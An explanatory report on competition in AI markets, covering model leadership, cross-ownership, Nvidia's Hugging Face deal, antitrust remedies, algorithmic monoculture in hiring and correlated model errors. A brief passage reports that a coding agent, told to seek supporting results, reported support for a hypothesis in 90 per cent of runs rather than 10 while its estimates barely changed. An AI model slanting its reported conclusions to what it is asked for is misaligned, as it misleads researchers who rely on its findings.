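The leading model changed six times in this period, but the leading company changed only twice. Google held the top score for 23 days, and OpenAI held it for the rest.

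Small revisions can change that count. Another edition of the scores puts Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in front for two weeks in February and March 2026. In the edition used here, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scores 161.0, just behind GPT-5.5 Pro. ProPakistani, citing Epoch AI's ranking, reported instead that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead by a point. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3, so differences this small mean little. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of leader between laboratories since GPT-4. On a separate index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, Anthropic ranked first in September 2026, OpenAI second and Meta third. The sources differ on who is ahead, but they all show several companies close together.

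Close competition between AI platforms gives buyers alternatives, which is good evidence against tipping. But the same four platforms could compete closely for years without anyone new being able to enter. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes judging such markets by a dashboard of six indices: market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. Frequent changes of leader are evidence about mobility, but they provide little evidence about entry or who controls the chips.

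Some new companies have entered the market. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 had matched the score of OpenAI's o3, the best until then. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4 took 5.0 × 10²⁶ calculations, more than seven times its figure for GPT-5. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models, were also founded in 2023 and used far less computation. A new company can apparently reach the frontier with an enormous budget, or get within several months of it with a much smaller one.

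Industry is more confident about competition. The consultancy RBB Economics wrote *Generative AI* (2026) for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. The report finds that prices are falling sharply, rivals keep overtaking market leaders, and start-ups are winning most of the new revenue from applications. It concludes that the evidence up to October 2026 is consistent with effective competition, and favours vigilance over broad intervention in advance.

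These findings are plausible, although an association would be expected to defend its members. They are also consistent with a market that is concentrated or becoming so. Prices can fall because costs are falling, or because well-funded companies are selling at a loss until weaker rivals give up. And a start-up that sells an application usually pays one of a few developers for the model inside it, so a thriving market for applications may depend on a concentrated market for models.

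### Shared owners and the next bust

Some apparent rivals also own stakes in others. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of it. Amazon and Google have both invested billions in Anthropic while competing with it with their own models. NDTV notes that Nvidia has backed both Anthropic and OpenAI.

A minority stake can weaken competition even if the investor never interferes. Suppose a cloud company makes 100 dollars from each customer who chooses its own model. If a customer instead chooses a developer that the company owns a quarter of, the company still gets 25 dollars as a shareholder, and perhaps another 20 from renting computers to that developer. Winning the customer is then worth only 55 dollars more than losing them, so the company has less reason to cut its price or improve its model.

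Contracts between cloud companies and AI developers can affect competition as much as market shares do. A 2025 FTC staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, said the developers had committed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. It warned that such terms could raise the cost of switching and give cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor. But the investments also funded challengers that might not otherwise exist.

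Market power among AI suppliers also affects who benefits from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton model an economy in which AI suppliers with market power sell to businesses that use AI in place of workers. Suppose a business pays a worker $100 for a task that an AI supplier can do at a cost of $20. If suppliers compete, the price falls towards $20 and most of the saving can reach the business's customers. A sole supplier could charge $95, and the business would still switch. The worker loses the job in both cases, but with a sole supplier the public gains almost nothing. The high price would attract new suppliers, so the harm lasts only while barriers keep them out.

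Those barriers might rise suddenly. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those that hit the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the Panic of 1893, bankers such as J. P. Morgan merged bankrupt American railways into a few large systems. An independent AI developer that must raise new money every year would be in trouble as soon as investors lost interest, while Microsoft or Google could pay for research with profits from other products.

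A bust would also make the purchases harder to stop, because competition authorities are more willing to approve a merger if the target would otherwise close and has no better buyer. Changes in which company leads before the crash would not prevent this, since a company can have the best model and still run out of money three months later.

Past infrastructure crashes left behind cheap assets, such as abandoned railway track, that newcomers could use. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* gives reasons to doubt that this would happen again, because the same large companies own the infrastructure and could profit from it in a boom or consolidate after a bust. But it suggests that open-weight models might serve a similar purpose. People can keep using a model they have already downloaded if the company that made it closes, although someone still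 has to pay to develop new ones.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In early September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The price includes about $11.9 billion for investors and up to about $1 billion in shares to retain employees, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

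Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish AI models and datasets for others to download, and writes free software for using them. It also sells tools to organisations that work with closed models, including chipmakers. UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal* cites Nvidia as saying that Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, over 200,000 companies, at least 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. In practice, many developers get access to open-weight models through Hugging Face.

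The Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the platform to harm its rivals. Nvidia could gain an advantage without removing anything from the platform, because most people who download a model want to run it immediately and so choose a chip that the accompanying software already supports well. If engineers at Hugging Face prepared each new model for Nvidia's chips first and for competing chips a month later, buyers who wanted the latest models would have another reason to choose Nvidia. The best model changes every seven weeks, so a month's delay would matter a good deal. Nvidia might also learn which models its customers were using and what rival chipmakers planned to support.

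Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that the platform will stay open to models, software, clouds and chips from the whole industry, and that using it will not require Nvidia's chips. Outsiders could easily check whether the site had blocked a competitor, but it is much harder to check whether Nvidia gives a competitor's chips the same attention as its own. Nvidia made a similar promise in December 2025 when it bought SchedMD, whose open-source software helps to run supercomputers. The Justice Department has examined that purchase too. Nvidia's conduct since buying SchedMD is one of the few ways to test its promises.

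Nvidia would have reasons to behave well. People who download open-weight models need chips to run them, so Nvidia profits from an active platform. If it favoured its own products too openly, developers could move. Most of the models are free to copy, and other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, already host many of them. Moving the community would be harder than moving the files, though, because developers publish where the users are and users search where the models are. The department's officials are also asking about Hugging Face's competitors, which bears on how realistic it would be for developers to leave.

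European authorities may not be able to review a deal like this. The European Commission normally examines mergers whose parties exceed certain revenue thresholds, and a company can be worth billions while its revenue is small. Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently, fell below those thresholds. Italy's competition authority used a power to call in smaller deals and referred it to the Commission, which approved it without conditions in December 2024. The Open Markets Institute criticised the approval in *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition*, calling the deal a means for Nvidia to reinforce its dominance.

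Nvidia objected to the review even though it ended in the company's favour. According to CNA's *Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court for probing AI startup Run:ai*, Nvidia argues that Italy's power was too loosely defined and discretionary to support a referral. It relies on *Illumina*, a 2024 judgment that stopped the Commission from taking referrals from countries that could not examine a deal under their own laws. Nvidia has asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision to accept the case, according to the notice in EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legal documents. The court heard the arguments over two days in March 2026, according to MLex's *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week* (2026). A win for Nvidia would leave the Run:ai purchase as it is, but could make it harder for the Commission to review small deals later. The ruling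 would affect the Hugging Face deal only if that deal also fell below the thresholds.

The Commission now has broader grounds to object to purchases it can review. On 9 September 2026 the General Court upheld the Commission's decision to stop Booking, the dominant online hotel-booking company, from buying the flight-booking company eTraveli. Mondaq's *EU General Court Upholds The Prohibition Of Booking/eTraveli* explains that the Commission may block a purchase in a neighbouring market if it strengthens a dominant buyer's "ecosystem" and makes future competition less likely. A chipmaker buying the main library of open models looks like such a case, though the Commission would have to prove the effect.

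France has a separate antitrust investigation into Nvidia. It began long before the Hugging Face deal, so its outcome won't decide whether Nvidia may buy the platform. Stanciuc (2026), in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, reported in July that the investigation was almost complete, bringing a formal ruling closer.

### Remedies that leave the pace of development alone

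Competition authorities can protect alternatives without asking anyone to develop AI more slowly. Merger control is the most direct method, since it can stop a larger company from absorbing a rival. But it works best on complete purchases, and much of the consolidation in AI takes other forms. A company can license a start-up's technology and hire its engineers, as Nvidia did with Groq, or buy a minority stake. National Law Review's *Competition Currents* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the US agencies asked the public whether to change the merger-filing exemptions for minority purchases, and that they expected to decide on next steps by the end of the year. Stricter rules could discourage people from founding or funding start-ups, since many do so in the hope of selling them to a large company.

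Interoperability makes it easier to leave a supplier. In the previous section's example, reducing the switching cost from 8 to 1 raised the value of testing an alternative from 0.6 to 2.7. Many model suppliers already accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so a programmer can sometimes switch models by changing a few lines of code. Interoperability is needed more at the chip layer, where software that ran equally well on any processor would remove much of the lock-in to CUDA. But an official standard could come too early if it fixed how people connect to AI systems before anyone knew the best way to do it.

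Data portability lets customers take their records with them when they change providers. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud companies from charging customers to switch, and a similar right could let people move their chat histories between assistants. Other obstacles would remain for a hospital that has adapted a closed model to its own work. It can export the records it used but not the adapted model, and it would have to test the replacement from the beginning.

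A non-discriminatory access rule would require suppliers to offer the same terms to everyone, including their own competitors. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, argue that control of the underlying infrastructure will determine whether entrepreneurs or a few large companies build future applications. The concern is realistic, since in June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding company. The rule would protect companies in that position, but regulators would have to separate unfair refusals from legitimate ones, such as those due to a shortage of computing capacity or a customer who might misuse the model. Unfair treatment is easier to identify in published prices than in the quality of technical support.

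Governments can also provide computing power to people who couldn't otherwise afford it. The British supercomputer Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia processors. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, the machine could match the training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about 52 days. Matching Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would take more than seven years. These figures leave out failed attempts and preliminary experiments, which can use much more computing. Public machines of this size could still plausibly sustain other approaches a few months behind the frontier, but they could not lead it. As long as governments build these machines with Nvidia processors, supporting variety among models also means buying more from the company that leads in chips.

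## Do competing AI models differ from one another?

Several companies now offer leading AI models, so a user can check one model's answer against another's. This only helps if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each give a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and a user goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

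or 2.8 per cent. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the second and third models add nothing.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the 15 models it tested tended to make the same mistakes. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among the models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If each model had been right 80 per cent of the time and their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not reveal which one.

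Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share components. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field contains the same crop.

### How a better ranking can produce worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can do worse even in normal years, whereas the farming analogy suggests that it does badly only in a disaster. In their model, two employers each want to hire one person from the same pool. One, chosen at random, hires the top candidate on its ranking, and the other then hires the top remaining candidate on its own ranking. Each employer can have its own recruiters rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor. The two teams of recruiters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The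 vendor's algorithm is more accurate than either team, but it would give both employers the same ranking, with the same mistakes.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to an employer. In the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor below 1. If that factor is 0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm, the recruiters put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm 60 per cent. The table gives the average value of the person an employer hires.

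| This employer uses | Other employer uses recruiters | Other employer uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other employer does, so both employers buy it and end up with 6.18 each. They would have had 6.21 each if both had kept their recruiters. The employer that hires second bears the loss, because when the ranking is shared it has to take the candidate the algorithm ranked second. If it used its own ranking, it would assess the remaining candidates independently and sometimes find a strong one the other employer missed.

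Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is an algorithm more accurate than them that creates this trap, if two conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either ranking must be better, on average, than that ranking's second choice. Second, an employer hiring second must do better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking.

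Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but they can fail in others. In the Plackett-Luce model, also standard, an employer loses nothing by sharing a ranking, so everyone should use the most accurate one available. With 15 candidates and occasional large misjudgements, an employer can even do better by copying its competitor's ranking than by using an independent one of equal accuracy.

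The trap also disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In the example above, it exists only when the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 per cent of the time. Below that range, it isn't worthwhile for both employers to buy the algorithm, and above it, they are better off sharing it. The losses can also be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4 per cent and another, with three employers, in which the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. But they can also construct cases in which the total value of the hires turns negative, if a bad employee costs more than they produce. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related model of hiring, and concludes that monoculture in that model doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

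A vendor could also combine several independent algorithms into one ranking and sell that to everyone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) simulated this shared ensemble and found that it produced the best hires. Separate algorithms came a close second, and a single shared algorithm did somewhat worse. So the damage comes from losing independent judgements, which a shared system can avoid by keeping them. But the ensemble needs members whose judgements differ, and the vote on Colombian law suggests that those of language models may not differ enough.

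### One vendor and three million job applicants

Job applicants worry instead that an algorithm used by many employers could shut the same person out of every job. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied this with records from pymetrics, which screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants, who made 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions from December 2018 to December 2022.

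Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then either recommended an applicant or did not. On average, it did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications. The study treats these as rejections because a position received about 2,400 applications on average, too many to review by hand.

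US regulators may investigate an employer if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3 per cent. Those positions received 25.87 per cent of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74 per cent of those from Asian applicants. These shares show where people applied, not how many failed because of bias. If both groups had been recommended in the positions at the rate of the most selected group, about 11,500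 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have succeeded. About 60 per cent of applicants did not report their race, so the true numbers are probably higher.

These disparities would matter just as much if each employer had bought its model from a different vendor. The evidence about monoculture comes from people who applied for several positions. Of those who applied for four, 10 per cent received no recommendations, as did 4 per cent of those who applied for ten. If every decision were independent and every position rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, these figures would be about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. The study's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also lower than the observed rate for every number of applications.

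This is partly because 42 models served more than one employer, so an applicant could receive exactly the same score twice. But few applicants were scored by the same model for two employers. More often, different models scored them using the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days and reused.

The independence baseline does not show what would have happened without a shared vendor. Some applicants are stronger than others, so even recruiters working separately would often reject the same people. Suppose half of all applicants have a 60 per cent chance of rejection at each employer and the other half a 20 per cent chance, and every employer decides separately, without an algorithm. The average rejection rate is 40 per cent. After four applications, (0.6⁴ + 0.2⁴) ÷ 2 = 6.6 per cent of people would be rejected by all four employers, compared with 2.6 per cent if everyone had the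 same 40 per cent chance.

Bommasani and colleagues address this with data from an earlier experiment, in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. But Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, which removed much of the variation that makes real recruiters agree. So the comparison makes it more plausible that the vendor increased repeated rejection, but it can't be used to estimate by how much. To measure the increase, researchers would have to send the same real applicants through a market with one vendor and a market with many.

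The study also tested whether rejected people could have succeeded by applying elsewhere. The researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 people. Each person received recommendations from at least 52 models. In a more realistic test, the researchers limited people to positions connected to those they had actually applied for. It then took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

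### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Employers can also screen applicants with general-purpose language models, and they have many to choose from. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of model leads to different decisions. They used two sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models and the other from 71. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

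In the collection of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. In the larger collection, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random errors. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, had more errors in common. One model from Google and another from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

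More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, models will become more alike as they improve. But models can share more errors than random guessing would produce because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Well-prepared students also fall for the same trick questions without copying from each other. A mistake in the answer key would also add shared errors, because every model that gave the right answer would be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

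Shared errors are a problem when one model marks another's work, which is now a common way to test AI. If the marker makes the same error as the model it is marking, it will mark the wrong answer as correct. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the markers overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

A Stanford-led team examined commercial systems for analysing text, images and speech between 2020 and 2022. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) reports that the systems all failed or all succeeded together more often than their individual error rates would predict. The team also compared three AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin conditions. On darker skin, the models' successes and failures coincided more than independence would predict, while on lighter skin they coincided slightly less. The dermatologists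 saw the same images and showed no such difference, so difficult images alone can't easily explain why the models failed together on darker skin.

Kim and colleagues also compared markets with one model and markets with many, though only in a simulation. The pymetrics records did not allow that comparison. They had 20 language models score 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and let each simulated employer interview the top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, almost every applicant would get an interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If all the employers used the same model for the same job, they would interview the same people, and 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview.

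Monoculture looked better for applicants once the simulation included job offers. Each employer could hire only one person, so when all of them wanted the same candidates, those candidates took the jobs they liked best and the remaining employers turned to lower-ranked candidates. The people who found work got jobs they ranked higher than when employers used different models. Sending many applications also helped less. When employers chose at random, someone who applied to 30 employers was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when every employer used the same model.

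Among the markets that used language models, employers did worst when they all shared a single model, as one would expect from Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem. They did best when they used the latest model from each of several companies, rather than a random and more varied selection. The latest models had more errors in common but were more accurate, and here accuracy mattered more.

### Do they write the same things?

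Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, which have no single right answer, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. For 79 per cent of requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to advertise a range of phone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

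By comparison, answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but two people writing about the same subject would also score higher than that. Jiang and colleagues offer this range only as a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sought a better baseline by comparing answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. So the models do repeat themselves, but a large part of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

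The best-known example in the original study is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated it with 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent of the answers mentioned a river. This may not show a lack of imagination, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus and the original study did not ask any people for metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from paid volunteers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. According to Kim and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett found in 2025 that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

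Users can get more variety by asking for it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried instructions such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly and more answers became hard to classify. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models with between 1 billion and 141 billion parameters. They found that the models were similar, but that varying the prompt produced some diversity.

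### When AI agents choose the method

A piece of research takes dozens of decisions. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents make those decisions in the same way. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had already analysed the same data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues gave this task to two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each 20 times with no memory of earlier runs.

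The agents did not settle on one standard analysis. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams'. Codex tried an average of 18 statistical models per run and Claude Code tried 53, compared with 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams. None of the agents' statistical models exactly matched a human one, but most of their estimates of immigration's effect were close to the human estimates.

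The number of statistical models is a weak measure of variety, because a researcher can produce dozens by changing one small setting at a time. Codex used the same basic technique, ordinary least squares regression, in 95 per cent of its runs. Both agents also differed from the human teams in the same direction when they combined several survey questions into one score, apparently because they chose a more uniform set of questions. The agents were therefore alike in some ways, even though the study found plenty of variety.

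These results are compatible with the repetitive metaphors. Suppose an analysis involves ten choices with two options each, and an agent picks its favourite 80 per cent of the time. Two runs agree on any one choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but on all ten with probability 0.68¹⁰, or about 2 per cent. Two runs will therefore almost always differ, even though the agent has a strong preference at every step. If thousands of scientists used that agent, the less popular options would still appear often, but the field would lean towards the agent's favourites.

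Prompting changed the agents' conclusions more than their estimates. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it reported support rose from 10 to 90 per cent, while the estimates barely changed. A variety of methods offers little protection if everyone who uses the agent asks for the same conclusion.

### Why models might converge

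Different companies' models may resemble each other for several reasons, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Rivals that train on the same web text can pick up the same misconceptions. They also build on similar designs and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. In Kim and colleagues' larger collection of models, a shared underlying design raised the rate of matching errors by nearly eight percentage points, and a shared company raised it by nearly seven. But their regression explained only a third of the variation between pairs of models.

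Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, which is cheaper than paying people to write them. The new model learns the older one's mistakes and turns of phrase along with its knowledge. Developers can do this by accident, since chatbots' answers are now all over the web. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and contamination with machine-written text as possible explanations for their results, but the companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to check.

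Preference tuning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a river metaphor and 40 per cent prefer a thief metaphor. A model rewarded for pleasing the majority does best by using the river metaphor every time. Developers usually limit how far tuning can move a model from its earlier behaviour, which weakens this effect. Tuning can still push different companies' models towards the same answer if their raters have similar tastes, even when the companies share no data.

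*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models produce less varied text and code than the human work they learned from, although it could not examine the full training data. Kim and colleagues report that this narrowing was worse in models that had been through preference tuning. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers, and found that automatic scoring models, of the kind used in tuning, agreed less well with people when the answers were of similar quality. A scoring model can therefore favour one answer when people have no preference. Separating the causes of the narrowing properly would require training several large models that differ in only one respect, which would be very expensive.

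### Would more competitors help?

Companies competing for customers have a reason to offer something their rivals don't, but they also all have a reason to offer what most customers want. Manish Raghavan's *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) studies this tension, partly by having language models play Scattergories, a word game that rewards answers no other player gives.

A simpler game shows how competing companies can all choose the same style even when users would gain from variety. Suppose an AI tool can produce a popular style worth 10 in total to its users or a niche style worth 4, and companies that choose the same style share its value equally. If two companies both choose the popular style, they earn 5 each. Switching to the niche style would earn only 4, so neither switches, and users get a total value of 10 instead of 14. If a third company enters, splitting the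 popular style three ways would earn each company only 3.3, so one moves to the niche.

This matches the broad pattern that *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) attributes to Raghavan: competitive pressure often reduces diversity, but stronger competition can partly restore it. Raghavan also found that a model that does well on its own may do badly against rivals. In the niche example, a tool that could only produce the popular style would earn 10 as a monopolist but could earn a third of that against rivals.

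However, adding models can make users worse off. Wei and colleagues credit Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025) with showing this for markets where developers serve users directly, and then show it for markets where platforms choose among other companies' models. In their example, two platforms offer one model each to two equally large groups of users, and each user goes to the platform whose model suits them better. The table shows how well each model serves each group.

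| Model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Model 3 (added later) | 0.91 | 0.77 |

At first, one platform offers model 1 and attracts group A, while the other offers model 2 and attracts group B. Average welfare is (0.90 + 0.80) ÷ 2 = 0.85. Then model 3 becomes available. It serves both groups better than model 1, so a platform that adopts it can take all the users of a rival still offering model 1. That rival then has to switch to model 2 or model 3. Each platform's payoff is its share of the users, weighted by how well it serves them. Model 2 would attract group B and give the rival a payoff of 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. Model 3 would split all the users between the two platforms and give it 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42. Both platforms therefore choose model 3. Group A gains 0.01, group B loses 0.03, and average welfare falls to 0.84.

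Each platform has half the users before and after, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index stays at 5,000 even though the number of models in use drops from two to one. The new model could have made users better off. If one platform had offered model 3 and the other model 2, average welfare would have been 0.855.

The example depends on each platform offering only one model. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft let customers choose from a long list, so group B could keep using model 2. The result is more relevant to products with a single built-in assistant, such as phones. Wei and colleagues also show that all platforms can settle on one model if a large enough majority of users prefers it. A two-thirds majority is enough if the model's advantage among those users is as large as any difference between models among everyone else.

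Adding suppliers is therefore an unreliable way to get variety, and buyers who need variety should check for it directly. A hospital that wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes could test candidates on cases the first model got wrong, and might sensibly choose one that does well on those cases even if it is slightly less accurate overall. Kim and colleagues urge organisations that publish leaderboards to track how often models make the same errors. This would take little extra work, because the organisations already have the models' answers.

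## Do shared benchmarks narrow AI research?

Shared benchmarks influence what AI researchers work on, but it is harder to show that they have narrowed the field. Researchers might have settled on the same methods anyway, and recent benchmarks have not lasted long. Convergence may last longer in the kind of task benchmarks use, since most rely on tasks that a computer can score.

### How a score steers research

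According to *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), government funders brought benchmarks into machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when support for AI collapsed. They wanted to know what their grants were producing. A common test let them compare teams with quite different methods, so scores have affected funding from the start.

Scores also affect publication and careers. Suppose a researcher finds a method that is two points less accurate than the best one but uses a tenth of the electricity. It will rank well down a leaderboard that lists only accuracy. Reviewers may reject the paper, and students will choose other topics. With fewer people working on it, the method improves more slowly than the leading method, so the gap is wider the following year, even if nobody has decided that electricity use is unimportant.

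The best-known example is ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images first released in 2009. *Data Engineering for Everyone* (2021) credits it with advancing image classification. An annual contest used part of the collection, with about 1,200 training images in each of a thousand categories. In 2012 a team from Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units). With five guesses allowed per image, AlexNet was wrong on about 15 per cent of images and the runner-up on about 26 per cent. Within a few years almost every leading entry was a neural network.

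The ImageNet contest suited methods that learn from many labelled examples. A program that could learn to recognise a new object from three pictures, as a child can, would have gained little from that ability when the contest supplied 1,200 pictures of it. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) gives ImageNet as a case of one test steering the designs that a whole field worked on. ImageNet's creators built it for recognising and locating objects, but Koch and colleagues note that researchers now regularly use it in work on generating images.

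### Has research actually narrowed?

Koch and colleagues measured how heavily researchers relied on the same datasets, using nearly 27,000 papers on 133 types of task. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which here is higher the more unevenly papers use a task's datasets. Suppose a task has four datasets, which papers have used 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. The differences between every pair of datasets add up to 180, so the coefficient, with a correction for small samples, is

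180 ÷ (4 × 100) × 4/3 = 0.60.

This was also the median for real tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker in language research, where whether the coefficient rose or fell depended on the statistical model.

Other counts show that researchers use datasets very unevenly. In every field that *DataFinder* (2023) examined, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the top 10 per cent of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90 per cent.

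However, the Gini coefficient can rise when researchers have more options. If people publish ten new datasets for the task in the example and each is used once, the coefficient rises from 0.60 to 0.80, even though the old datasets are as popular as before. A task with only two datasets, each used equally, would score 0. The coefficient measures how evenly researchers spread their work across datasets and doesn't measure how different their methods are.

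*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) measured the diversity of topics in about 100,000 AI papers posted online up to August 2020. A program identified the topics by grouping words that tended to occur together in the papers' abstracts. The study used three measures of diversity. Balance is how evenly papers are spread over topics. Weitzman diversity is how far apart the topics are, however few papers each one has. Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adding up the results, with each pair counted twice. If a field splits evenly between two topics at a distance of 0.8, its Rao-Stirling score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If nine-tenths of the papers move to one topic, the score falls to 0.14, but the Weitzman score stays the same because both topics still exist.

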